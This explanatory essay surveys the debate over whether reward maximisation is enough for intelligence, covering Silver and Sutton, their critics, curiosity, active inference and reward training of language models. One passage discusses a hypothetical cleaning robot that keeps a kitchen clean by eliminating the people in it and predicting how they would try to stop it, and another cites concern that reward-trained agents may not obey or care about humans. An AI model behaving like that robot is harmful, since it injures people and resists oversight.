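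In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) turn the idea that goals come first into a formal theory. Like Bowling and colleagues, they define a goal as a preference between gambles on histories, which they call distributions over experiences. But they think an agent's goal determines both how it divides the world into situations and what reward it attaches to each, rather than assuming that the division already exists. Someone who only wants to walk to the park can treat every route there as the same. If they also want a coffee on the way, they have to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. Amir and colleagues take this idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people class different objects as cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking.

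This theory is compatible with the reward hypothesis, because a goal that comes before any reward may still satisfy all five axioms. Letting the agent that wants exactly one coffee record whether it has had a cup looked like something its designer added so that a reward would fit. But if Amir and colleagues are right, an agent with that goal would already distinguish the first cup from the second, while an agent that wanted as much coffee as possible would have no reason to.

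## Whether maximising reward would be enough for intelligence

The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can express, and it leaves open how much intelligence an agent needs to reach them. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reward is enough* that an agent in a complicated world needs a great deal of intelligence to maximise even a very simple reward. Their reward-is-enough hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment.

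One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is freedom from hunger. The squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It may also have to bluff about where its nuts are so other animals don't steal them. It needs no separate reward for remembering or bluffing, because a squirrel that does these things badly will go hungry. Another example is a kitchen robot whose reward is cleanliness, which a person judges by looking in occasionally. The robot has to tell clean plates from dirty ones, predict from conversation when someone is about to make a mess, and encourage young children to make less mess.

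Silver and colleagues claim that these abilities will appear without being rewarded directly. This is stronger than saying that a designer could reward each ability, just as one can write a reward for any policy. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, or build a company.

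Their argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A rich environment demands many abilities from whatever succeeds in it, including perception, knowledge, planning and social skill.
2. Reward measures success.
3. Therefore an agent that is good enough at maximising reward in a rich environment will have those abilities.

### What intelligence is for and how it arises

The conclusion is about what abilities are for, and an agent can have abilities it never learned. In Silver and colleagues' example, a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn how. This ability fits the hypothesis because it helps the gazelle survive, even though no reward in the gazelle's life taught it to run.

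Silver and colleagues separately conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment would acquire these abilities. This is a claim about what reward can produce, and it could be false even if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a box has 20 switches and opens only when all of them are set correctly. There are about a million (2²⁰) settings, and every wrong one earns nothing, so the learner can't tell whether it is getting closer. At one setting a minute, it would need about a year on average to open the box. Trial and error can therefore be a very slow way to find the best behaviour, even when that behaviour is easy to describe. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how fast their agents would learn, and they accept that environments can be constructed in which learning fails.

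Silver and colleagues' best evidence for the conjecture is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its reward was 0 until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had used separate methods for openings, tactics and endgames, and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned all three together and found new openings. The same algorithm also learned chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. So a single reward can produce several abilities that nobody rewarded separately, at least in board games, which Silver and colleagues acknowledge are much narrower than the natural world.

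### Whether a rich world demands intelligence

Many living things succeed in the natural world without much intelligence. An oak can do well in the same wood as a squirrel without recognising or remembering nuts. Glukhov (2022) points out in *Reward is not enough* that plants have the greatest total mass of any type of organism, with bacteria a distant second.

Silver and colleagues can answer this because they count an agent's body as part of its environment. An oak can't walk, so it has no use for a map of the wood, and in their sense it doesn't share the squirrel's environment. But this makes the first premise less general, because a complicated world then requires intelligence only of an agent whose body lets it use intelligence to get more reward.

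The argument also depends on how close the agent comes to the maximum. Suppose that a squirrel which remembers where it buried its nuts recovers 100 of them in a winter, while one that relies on smell recovers 90. A squirrel needs a good memory to recover the most nuts, but it can do nearly as well without one. Real animals and machines don't reach the maximum, so the argument gives us reason to expect an ability only when an agent without it would lose a lot of reward.

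Glukhov denies that a robot rewarded for cleanliness would need all the abilities on the list. It could keep the kitchen clean for ever by getting rid of the plates, the pets, the children and their parents. This shows that a reward can fail to produce the behaviour its designer wanted, but the robot would still need intelligence, including perception, planning and probably some ability to predict how people would try to stop it. The objection is stronger against the claim that cleanliness requires particular skills, such as encouraging children, because the robot may find a way to maximise its reward without those skills.

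### Whether the claim can be tested

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He also thinks it is circular, because Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence as the result of maximising reward. Roitblat compares this to the bachelor in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid* who says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

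This is a fair objection if "intelligence" only means getting reward. But Silver and colleagues also make claims about memory, perception and language, which an experimenter can recognise without knowing the agent's reward. For example, someone could build a robot rewarded for cleanliness and test whether it learns to remember where the cups are, so the claim that it will isn't true by definition.

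A negative result would be hard to interpret, though. If the robot never learned to talk, a defender could reply that the kitchen wasn't rich enough or that the learning method was too weak. McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of course slides based on the paper, describes the hypothesis as a thought experiment and warns that most environments in reinforcement learning research are not rich enough. To test the hypothesis properly, a researcher would have to name the environment, the reward and the expected ability before training, and show, without relying on the result, that an agent lacking the ability would get much less reward.

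Roitblat also worries that people can invent a purpose for any ability after the fact. He borrows an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, the decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice. These spaces are an unavoidable result of putting a dome on arches, though they look as if the architect designed them to hold decoration. Some mental abilities could be by-products too. People who solve Sudoku puzzles may be using a talent for spotting patterns that was useful for something else.

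The linguist Noam Chomsky had made a similar complaint about Skinner's 1957 book explaining language by reinforcement. In the lever box, a reinforcer is something definite, such as a pellet. But *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (Chomsky, 1959) points out that, for Skinner, a child also reinforces itself by imitating aeroplanes, and readers who live centuries later can reinforce a writer. In such cases the reinforcer doesn't have to reach the person or even exist, because hoping for it is enough. Chomsky concluded that "X is reinforced by Y" had come to mean only that X wants or likes Y.

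He found the same problem in Skinner's account of what prompts people to speak. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would say that some subtle property of the painting controls the response. But the person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, and Skinner would then have to name a different property. Skinner can identify the property only after hearing the remark, so his theory can't predict what the person will say.

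Chomsky's complaint applies better to animals than to machines. AlphaZero's programmers set its reward before it played a game, so anyone can check whether it learned to earn more reward. Silver and colleagues suggest that a squirrel might be maximising satiation, survival time or reproductive success, or minimising pain, and they think the choice matters little because each would require similar abilities. If so, the hypothesis doesn't depend on finding the right reward, but it's also hard to imagine what a squirrel could do that would show it wasn't maximising one of these rewards.

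The list of possible rewards is even longer for people. Glukhov argues that a typical innovator can expect little or no reward, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. A defender of reward maximisation can make the expected reward positive by counting a sense of calling or personal fulfilment. Chomsky mentioned researchers who work feverishly on a problem that nobody else thinks important. They may well find the work fulfilling, but if the only evidence of fulfilment is that they keep working, fulfilment can't explain why they do. A psychologist would need to measure it some other way, perhaps by asking people about their work and using their answers to predict who will give up.

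Chomsky also denied that children can learn language only if adults carefully reward them for speaking correctly. He observed that a young child of immigrant parents may pick up a second language from other children in the street with amazing speed. This is evidence against the need for careful teaching by reward, but the account Silver and colleagues give doesn't require a teacher. They suggest that language brings its own benefits, such as avoiding danger by understanding a warning. A child playing in the street may likewise get the ball by asking for it in the right words.

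Some of Chomsky's evidence came from animals that learned without any obvious benefit. Monkeys and apes solved complicated mechanical puzzles that experimenters had simply left in their cages. Chomsky objected to explaining this by a drive to explore or handle things when the only evidence for the drive was the learning it was supposed to explain.

### What the reward leaves out

Roitblat argues that rewards "select among available alternatives but they cannot create those alternatives". A mouse in a dark cave will not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat, however useful that would be. Even Skinner's experiments relied on what the animals already tended to do. Rats readily touch levers, and later researchers found that pigeons will peck a lit disc in a dark box without any reward.

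AlphaZero had similar help from its designers, who gave it the rules of the game, a way to represent positions, a list of possible moves and a method for searching through them. It didn't have to discover that players take turns or which actions count as moves. Roitblat concludes that much of the intelligence belonged to the people who turned Go into a problem of this form, and he doubts that the program could have learned Monopoly.

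He is right that these things matter, but his point about selection is too strong. AlphaZero's designers gave it every legal move, but not the sequences of moves that made its openings new. Similarly, Skinner's step-by-step rewards produced lever presses that untrained rats seldom make. Selection can produce something new if small changes build on one another, but it needs variation to start from, and in AlphaZero's case people decided what could vary.

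Silver and colleagues accept that an agent may need knowledge from evolution or its designer, and point out that experience can't supply knowledge an agent needs before it has any experience. "Enough" therefore means that an agent with a suitable body, learning method and environment needs no *goal* besides reward. This is more defensible than claiming that reward is the only ingredient, but it leaves much of the explanation of intelligence to the other ingredients.

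Glukhov thinks the designer must supply even more in a real kitchen. A robot can't learn by trial and error that it mustn't kill anyone, because even one death is unacceptable, so it needs that rule from the start. When the family gets a parakeet, someone must check that the old rules still protect it. All these rules could be built into the reward, but a person would have to think of them first, and "cleanliness" would no longer be a simple goal from which the rest follows.

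A defender could answer that people learn not to kill without trying it, often because someone tells them. Silver and colleagues say that an agent may learn by watching others in its environment, including by seeing what not to copy. That answers part of the objection, but the robot still has to be safe while learning, and its reward has to make it care about what people tell it.

Glukhov also regards the hypothesis as a return to behaviourism. Situations, actions and rewards correspond closely to Skinner's stimuli, responses and reinforcers. Silver and colleagues had tried to distinguish it from behaviourism by saying that a reinforcement learning agent can build and use an internal state, such as a memory or a model of its surroundings. Glukhov replies that even Skinner didn't deny that animals have internal states, but thought them less important than the animal's history.

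The disagreement is partly about what counts as behaviourism, but internal states make a practical difference. A learner with a model, for example, behaves differently in a devaluation test from one with only stored values. Glukhov sees only a difference of degree between AlphaZero and a set of matchboxes that can learn a simple six-pawn game by linking each position to the moves that have led to wins. But AlphaZero searches through possible moves before it plays, and the matchboxes have no way to look ahead.

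His claim that reward can never lead to inventions is less convincing. He distinguishes improving a method from inventing one, and gives the example of error-correcting codes. Sending a message several times is a simple way to protect it from errors, and one could find the best number of repetitions by gradual adjustment. He thinks block codes, which add a short summary to each piece of data so that a computer can repair it, require a human inventor. But that people invented them doesn't show that a reward learner couldn't, and if Silver and colleagues are right that people are themselves reward learners, then a reward learner did invent them.

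### Natural selection as a precedent

Evolution is the most impressive example of a simple process producing intelligence. Silver and colleagues suggest that one can treat reproductive success as a reward, and the intelligence of animals and people as a result of maximising it. If that were right, maximising reward would already have produced intelligence at least once.

Natural selection, however, differs from reward learning in that it can change a population without any individual learning. Suppose there are 100 squirrels that remember where they buried their nuts and 100 that forget. Each squirrel's offspring take after it, and each generation replaces the last. If those that remember leave an average of 1.1 surviving offspring each and those that forget leave 0.9, after ten generations about 259 will remember and 35 will forget. Squirrels with good memories will have gone from half the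 population to 88 per cent of it, but no squirrel's memory will have improved. Leaving many descendants doesn't reinforce a squirrel's behaviour, and a squirrel that starves can't learn from its mistake.

If the whole lineage is treated as the agent and its growth as the reward, the thing that gets the reward isn't the thing that becomes intelligent. Roitblat similarly argues that if the reward in evolution is the passing on of a gene, it goes to something that can't be intelligent. Evolution shows that selection among many slightly different copies can produce intelligent individuals. This supports Dennett's view that intelligence comes from generating options and selecting among them, but it isn't a case of an individual becoming intelligent by being rewarded.

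Glukhov adds that evolution doesn't aim at reproductive success. He says that most genetic changes make no difference to fitness, that selection mainly removes harmful ones, and that evolution doesn't necessarily lead to more complex organisms. He also notes that apes and humans usually have one baby at a time, which he considers a step back from having litters. This is weak evidence, because parents who have fewer young may keep more of them alive.

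Silver and colleagues partly recognise the difference between evolution and learning. They suggest that natural selection may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning to maximise an intrinsic (internal) reward may explain how it develops into an adult brain. For example, a squirrel might learn to reduce its hunger and so leave more offspring without aiming to. This division is sensible, but it uses reward to explain learning within a lifetime. Tolman's and Collins's experiments cast doubt on whether reward drives most of that learning, and pointing to evolution can't settle the question.

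### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which Crouse reported on that April in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (2025). They divide recent AI into an era of simulation, when programs such as AlphaZero learned from reward in games, and an era of human data, when language models learned mainly from what people had written. They expect an era in which agents learn mostly from their own experience of the world.

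Silver and Sutton want these agents to have *grounded* rewards, which come from the results of an action instead of an expert's prior opinion of it. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who ate the cake and reported whether it was tasty, instead of from an expert who only read the recipe. They argue that an agent which depends on prior judgement can't discover anything that the judge fails to appreciate.

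The essay restates the 2021 hypothesis more cautiously, as "an argument" that a single grounded reward, maximised very effectively, may be sufficient for broadly capable intelligence. It concedes that a single reward doesn't seem to suit a general-purpose AI that users can steer towards what they want. It suggests letting a neural network choose the reward to fit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and for someone learning Spanish it might use exam results. The user's satisfaction would then help correct the network's choices.

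One could still call user satisfaction the single overall reward, as Silver and Sutton point out. But the pebble collector needed only a fixed rule and a complicated world, whereas the fitness assistant needs continuing human judgement about what to reward. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, objects that the essay doesn't explain which observations should become rewards or which should win when they conflict. If a user walks at midnight, the steps go up and the hours of sleep go down, and the heart rate monitor can't determine which matters more. (Vamplew and colleagues' objection to combining everything into one number applies here too.)

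Silver and Sutton also admit that the reward learners of the simulation era didn't progress from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones whose rewards seem ill-defined. Their main example of progress since then is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by trial and error. This is evidence that a learner can use reward to go well beyond its initial examples. But a proof checker gives an exact verdict, like the rules of Go, so AlphaProof is weaker evidence about goals such as health or education.

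Sutton presented the essay's ideas again in a talk posted by the Canadian AI institute Amii as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees with the essay that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone already knows how to make such agents follow commands or care about human welfare. His objection resembles Glukhov's worry about the kitchen robot, except that Byrnes thinks the danger comes from reward learning working well.

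### Whether anything else could be enough

In their closing discussion, Silver and colleagues consider what else might produce intelligence. Prediction and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, can help an agent understand its experience, but neither is enough for it to choose what to do. For example, an agent could predict perfectly that it will rain and have no reason to prefer being dry. They also object to the theory that brains minimise surprise, because it doesn't allow a designer to direct an agent towards many different goals.

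"Reward Is Enough" accepts that an agent might acquire every human ability by copying enough human behaviour, but objects that such an agent would be limited to what people already do and couldn't pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. Similarly, an agent that had only many recordings of squirrels gathering nuts would be unlikely to learn how to build a nut harvester. It could combine what it had seen in new ways, but it couldn't find and correct its mistakes without trying things out.

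These arguments give reason to think that an agent needs some way to choose actions and test its ideas, but they don't show that it has to be reward. "Interaction + Goals are enough", an alternative title suggested in the McGill slides, fits the arguments more closely, since an agent could act on a goal and check the results without receiving a number at each step. Silver and colleagues also compare prediction and reward unevenly. They reject prediction because it isn't enough on its own, but they consider reward together with a body, a learning method and a rich environment. An agent that predicts well might need only a fairly simple rule for choosing actions.

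Silver and colleagues extend their hypothesis to *all* intelligence, but most of their argument concerns what reward could achieve. If an agent trained with one simple reward learned to talk, plan and make friends, that would refute the view that trial and error can only produce habits. It wouldn't show that all intelligence arises this way, because intelligence might have other sources too. A newborn gazelle, for example, can run from a lion without having learned to from reward. If natural selection isn't a kind of reward, that ability has some other source.

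## Learning without an external reward

A newborn gazelle can run without having learned to. Tolman's rats did have to learn their maze, but they learned much of it before anyone put food there. Either animals can learn without reward, or the rats got a reward that observers couldn't see.

An *external* reward comes from outside the learner, as when an experimenter delivers a food pellet or a programmer awards +1 for a win. An *intrinsic* reward is one the learner computes from its own state, such as how much it has just learned. The difference is clearer in programs than in animals, because a pellet is rewarding only through the brain's response to it, so in one sense every reward an animal gets is internal.

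### Curiosity and evolved rewards

In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding artificial agents for learning. Such an agent has a model that predicts what it will observe, and its reward is the amount by which the model improves. It would be simpler to reward the agent for being surprised, but this can go wrong. Suppose a robot can watch a blank wall, a screen of random static or a toy train on a track:

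| What the robot watches | Prediction error on four visits | Total reward for surprise | Total reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random static | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 0 |
| Toy train | 8, 5, 3, 3 | 19 | 5 |

A robot rewarded for surprise will watch static forever, because it can never learn to predict what comes next. If it is instead rewarded for improving its predictions, it will watch a train until it has nothing more to learn, then look for something else.

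Satinder Singh, Andrew Barto and Nuttapong Chentanez tried a related idea in a simulated playroom in 2004. Their agent got an intrinsic reward when a light or sound changed in a way it hadn't predicted. Once it could reliably produce one effect, the reward for that effect faded and the agent moved on to harder ones. When the researchers added an external reward for a difficult task, the agent learned the task faster because it could combine skills it already had.

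Curiosity can make an otherwise hopeless task manageable, such as opening the box with 20 switches by trial and error. If a small lamp lit up whenever a switch was in the right position, a learner curious about the lamps could test the switches one at a time and soon open the box. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) mentions a program inspired by curiosity that got record scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game known for being hard to explore.

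Ady and colleagues think that most such programs still lack an important kind of curiosity. Someone reading a novel may come across a splash of dark fluid on the wall of a tidy room. She wants to know how it got there, and she stops wondering when she finds out. Her curiosity is about one particular thing she knows she doesn't know, whereas a reward for novelty sends an agent towards whatever is new. Ady and colleagues built an agent that looked for particular targets in a simple grid and came to prefer places that made it curious, though it still learned by reinforcement.

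A curious agent still tries to maximise a single number, as Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agent-centric learning*. This is the usual reply to the claim that curiosity replaces reward. They propose that an agent should instead try to increase its control over its own knowledge. They adapt a measure called empowerment, which is high when an agent's actions can reliably lead to many different results. For example, an agent in a room with four doors that lead to four different places has an empowerment of 2 bits. If every door leads to a random place, its empowerment is zero. In the building game Minecraft, their agent would learn about materials and techniques instead of putting all its resources into one fortress. But their proposal uses empowerment as an intrinsic reward, so it too gives the agent a number to maximise.

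Something also has to determine the intrinsic reward. Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto suggested in 2009 that evolution does this for animals. They searched by computer through many reward functions and kept the ones whose agents ate the most over a lifetime. In one experiment, food appeared in boxes only during the second half of each agent's life. The best reward functions also rewarded opening boxes, so the agents spent the first half opening empty boxes for no apparent benefit and had already practised when the food arrived.

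These agents learned to open boxes before they ever found food in them, so they didn't learn to do so from food. They learned from a reward for opening boxes. One could call food the real reward only in the sense that the reward for opening boxes survived the search solely because it led to more eating.

Curiosity therefore shows that learning doesn't need an external reward, but not that it can happen without any reward. Anyone can find a program's intrinsic reward by reading its code. It is harder to tell whether curiosity rewarded Tolman's rats, and Chomsky's complaint applies if the only evidence that they were curious is that they learned the maze.

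### Keeping the body in balance

Bodily needs give a more definite account of where reward comes from. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, avoid the circle of defining reward as whatever animals pursue, because they define it by the state of the body. Each regulated quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point, and the animal's *drive* measures how far its body is from those set points. The reward is then the reduction in drive:

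reward = drive before − drive after

In the simplest case, drive is the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point for water is 100 and a drink adds 20. An animal at 60 moves from a distance of 40 to a distance of 20, so the drink gives it a reward of +20. An animal at 95 goes past the set point to 115, so its distance rises from 5 to 15 and the same drink is a punishment, with a reward of −10.

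Keramati and Gutkin think drive rises faster than distance. If it rises with the square of the distance, the drink is worth 40² − 20² = 1,200 to an animal at 60, but only 20² − 0² = 400 to an animal at 80, even though it reduces the distance by 20 in both cases. This fits evidence that rats work harder for food the longer they have gone without it.

They also prove that if an animal discounts later rewards, the behaviour that earns it the most reward is the one that keeps its body closest to the set point over time. Suppose, using simple distances again, that one animal goes from 60 to 80 and then to the set point of 100, while another drops from 60 to 30 before reaching 100. The first gets rewards of 20 and 20, and the second gets −30 and 70. Without discounting, both get 40 in total, because only the start and end points matter. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first gets 20 + 18 = 38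 and the second gets −30 + 63 = 33, so the route that stays closer to the set point earns more.

A thermostat also keeps something near a set point, but it acts only after the temperature has changed. Animals can learn to act beforehand. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, animals were given a distinctive signal each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell on the first day, but the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. The simulated animals learned this too, because a larger distance from the set point counted as a punishment.

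The reward seems to depend on what the brain expects a drink to do. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount directly to their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and other sensations to estimate how much a drink will help. This would explain why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

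Keramati and Gutkin state explicitly what the reward is in their theory. The theory needs no outside judge, but the animal still learns from one number that combines all its needs. They also point out that this number can measure *surprise* in the technical sense, which is how improbable it is to find that animal in that state. A very thirsty animal is in an improbable state because animals of its kind usually get enough water.

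### Active inference

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, try to do without reward altogether. They argue that an organism must avoid states that are surprising for its kind, because it can survive only in a narrow range of states, as a fish survives only in water. It can't calculate surprise directly, so it reduces *free energy*, a quantity that is never lower than surprise and that it can calculate from its sensations and its model of the world.

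An organism can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs or by acting. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can accept that the room is cold or put on a coat. In active inference, the theory developed by Friston and colleagues, the choice depends on how confidently the person expects to be warm. Someone who expects it very confidently will act to get warm.

Friston and colleagues say that people who hear this theory always object that it implies they should close their eyes or stay in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. They reply that dehydration or low blood sugar would soon surprise anyone who tried it. But a person who has gone without water for two days could easily predict being thirsty on the third. Thirst remains surprising only if the organism keeps expecting to have enough water, regardless of its recent experience. That expectation serves the same function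 as Keramati and Gutkin's set point.

Friston and colleagues tested the theory on a standard problem in reinforcement learning, in which a car has to park near the top of a hill. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. A reinforcement learning agent would normally get a reward for reaching the right place. Friston and colleagues instead created a training environment in which extra forces carried the car there. They switched off the car's ability to act and gave it random pushes in 16 short trials, while it learned how its position and speed normally changed. Then they removed the extra forces and let it act. The car still expected to move as it had in training, so it used its engine to move that way. It backed away from the goal, gained speed and climbed the hill, even when a simulated wind pushed it about.

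The car reached its goal without ever receiving a reward, which is a success for the theory. But Friston and colleagues chose the goal, adjusting the forces until the car ended up where they wanted it, and they acknowledge that the training environment encodes an "implicit cost-function". They also made the task easier by giving the car equations of the right form, so it only had to learn their parameters. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, a later agent solves a similar problem without learning any values, but only "when supplied with a cost-function".

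The closest connection between expectations and reward is a formula that Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, use to turn any reward into a set of preferences:

preferred probability of a state ∝ exp(β × reward)

A state with a higher reward has a higher preferred probability, and β determines how strongly the agent favours it. Suppose that the hilltop has a reward of 2, the valley has a reward of 0, and β is 1. The agent then prefers to be on the hilltop 88 per cent of the time and in the valley 12 per cent. It chooses the plan whose predicted results match those percentages most closely:

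| Plan | Expected reward | Mismatch with preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the hilltop | 2 | 0.13 |
| Hilltop 88%, valley 12% | 1.76 | 0 |
| Always in the valley | 0 | 2.13 |

An agent that maximises reward would choose to be on the hilltop all the time, while the active inference agent would choose the mixed plan. As with the animal that had a limited budget for risk, no choice of rewards for the two places can make the mixed plan better than both pure plans. *Active inference* (2019) therefore seems right to call the contrast between rewards and preferences a "false distinction" in one sense, since each can be converted into the other. It also seems right to insist that matching a set of probabilities differs from maximising reward.

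The difference disappears as β grows. With a β of 5, the agent prefers the hilltop more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as β increases without limit, the standard form of active inference chooses the best action for reward when it plans one step ahead. It does not always do so when it plans further, because it takes into account futures in which the agent would later act badly. A newer form considers only the actions the agent would choose later and finds the best plan for any fixed number of steps.

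Some researchers have brought active inference and reinforcement learning even closer. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, treat the quantity that an active inference agent minimises as a negative value function. *Decision, Inference, and Information* reports that, under one assumption about the agent's default behaviour, active inference produces the same policy as a form of reinforcement learning that also favours varied actions.

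Supporters of active inference have their own objection to reward. According to *The hierarchically mechanistic mind*, it is circular to define the best behaviour as whatever leads to valuable outcomes and then define value by the best behaviour. But Friston and colleagues come close to circularity themselves when they write that a kind of organism exists because it stays within a limited range of states, and that it stays within this range because it exists. The most informative explanation of why an animal expects to have enough water seems to be that animals without this expectation died, and a defender of reward could use the same explanation.

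### Predicting text

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, begin their training without any preferred state of the world. The model sees some text, such as "The squirrel buried the", and gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that might come next. These pieces are called tokens. The training program then makes the token that actually came next more probable. A common measure of the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the model gave "nut" a probability of 0.25, the error is 1.39, and if it gave "nut" 0.5, the error is 0.69. The model's guess has no effect on the text that follows, so it never has to deal with the consequences of a bad one. (Butlin's network that copied the rat learned in a similar way.)

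The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that next-token prediction is reinforcement learning in which each episode is one token long and the model is rewarded for how well it predicted that token.

One can describe the training this way, but the learner gets more information than a reward would give it. Suppose it chooses from 50,000 tokens and guesses "bone". A reward of 0 would rule out only "bone" and leave 49,999 possibilities, whereas the training text shows that the answer was "nut". The model's behaviour can be described as maximising reward, as almost any behaviour can, but this first stage of training doesn't use reward in the usual sense. Patel himself notes that a model trained only on final results may get very little information from an attempt tens of thousands of tokens long.

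A model trained on a simple task can still have complex inner workings. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude predicting where a line of text will break. Anthropic researchers found that Claude represents features of the problem as spirals in a six-dimensional space and rotates them to do something like a calculation. Nobody designed this method or rewarded the model for using it.

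### What reward training adds to language models

Developers usually train language models further with reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Many researchers believed that this training taught models new ways to reason, as AlphaZero had learned new ways to play Go.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after reward training. Each model could try a problem up to hundreds of times, and the problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model with a 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt will usually fail the first time, but it has about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶) of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

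The reward-trained models did better than the original models when each had one attempt at a problem. The original models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts.

Training with rewards can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of two problems. If training raises its chance on one to 90 per cent and lowers its chance on the other to zero, its average success rate at one attempt rises from 2 to 45 per cent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only one. Yue and colleagues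 found that success at one attempt rose during training from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on the training problems, while the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

The original models might have reached some correct answers by luck, so the researchers checked the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had answered 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The researchers also found that solutions from a reward-trained model were among those the original model was already most likely to write, though they tested this on only two problems.

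This resembles Tolman's view that reward mainly affects whether an animal uses what it knows. The models learned their methods from text, and reward made them more likely to use the ones that worked. But whether reward added any ability depends partly on how many attempts are allowed. Yue and colleagues admit that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. They think a few hundred attempts is a reasonable limit, but a person who can't recognise the right answer gains little from a model that gives it once in 256 attempts. If being able to solve a problem includes finding the answer in few attempts, reward training clearly improved the models' ability.

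The result also depends on the training. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models and left open whether much more reward training would change the result. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported later in 2025 that it could. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, with measures to stop its answers from becoming too similar. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. This is evidence against a fixed limit, although the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions.

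*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes another way past the limit. The method finds problems that the model can barely solve or can't solve, gives it a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reward to strengthen what it has learned. This improved results in three model families, at both one attempt and 256. The results show that training with reward can take a model beyond its starting abilities, but they don't show that reward alone caused the improvement, because the teacher may have supplied the new methods. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model could solve more problems after learning from a stronger model's worked solutions, without reward.

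### Sutton's objection to text predictors

Sutton thinks that a model trained to predict text lacks a basic part of intelligence. He told Patel in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that he likes McCarthy's definition of intelligence, and that without goals "you're just a behaving system". When Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world."

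Sutton also argued that these models have no way to check whether their output is right. A squirrel that expects to find a nut under a tree can look and see. A language model learns from what people wrote, and a surprising reply from a user later doesn't change what it has learned. Patel objected that a model can predict a user's reply if asked, and that it can notice a mistake in its own reasoning and start again. Sutton replied that the model still wouldn't learn when its prediction turned out to be wrong.

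Sutton counts prediction, along with trial and error, among the basic ways that animals learn, so he doesn't claim that all learning needs reward. But he denies that animals learn from examples of what they should do. A baby may hear a word and want to make the same sound, but nobody can show it how to move its tongue. Patel brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that people in the Arctic learned to hunt seals by copying their elders, because nobody could work out such a long process alone. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to what all animals do.

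Sutton's argument from goals is strongest against a model that has only learned to predict text. But McCarthy's definition requires the *ability* to achieve goals, and even such a model might be able to achieve goals that its users give it. The argument is weaker still against a model that has been trained with rewards. Sutton agreed that a model trained to find mathematical proofs has, in some way, the goal of finding them. He thinks this is different from learning how the physical world works, because a model can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn the consequences of a physical action from experience.

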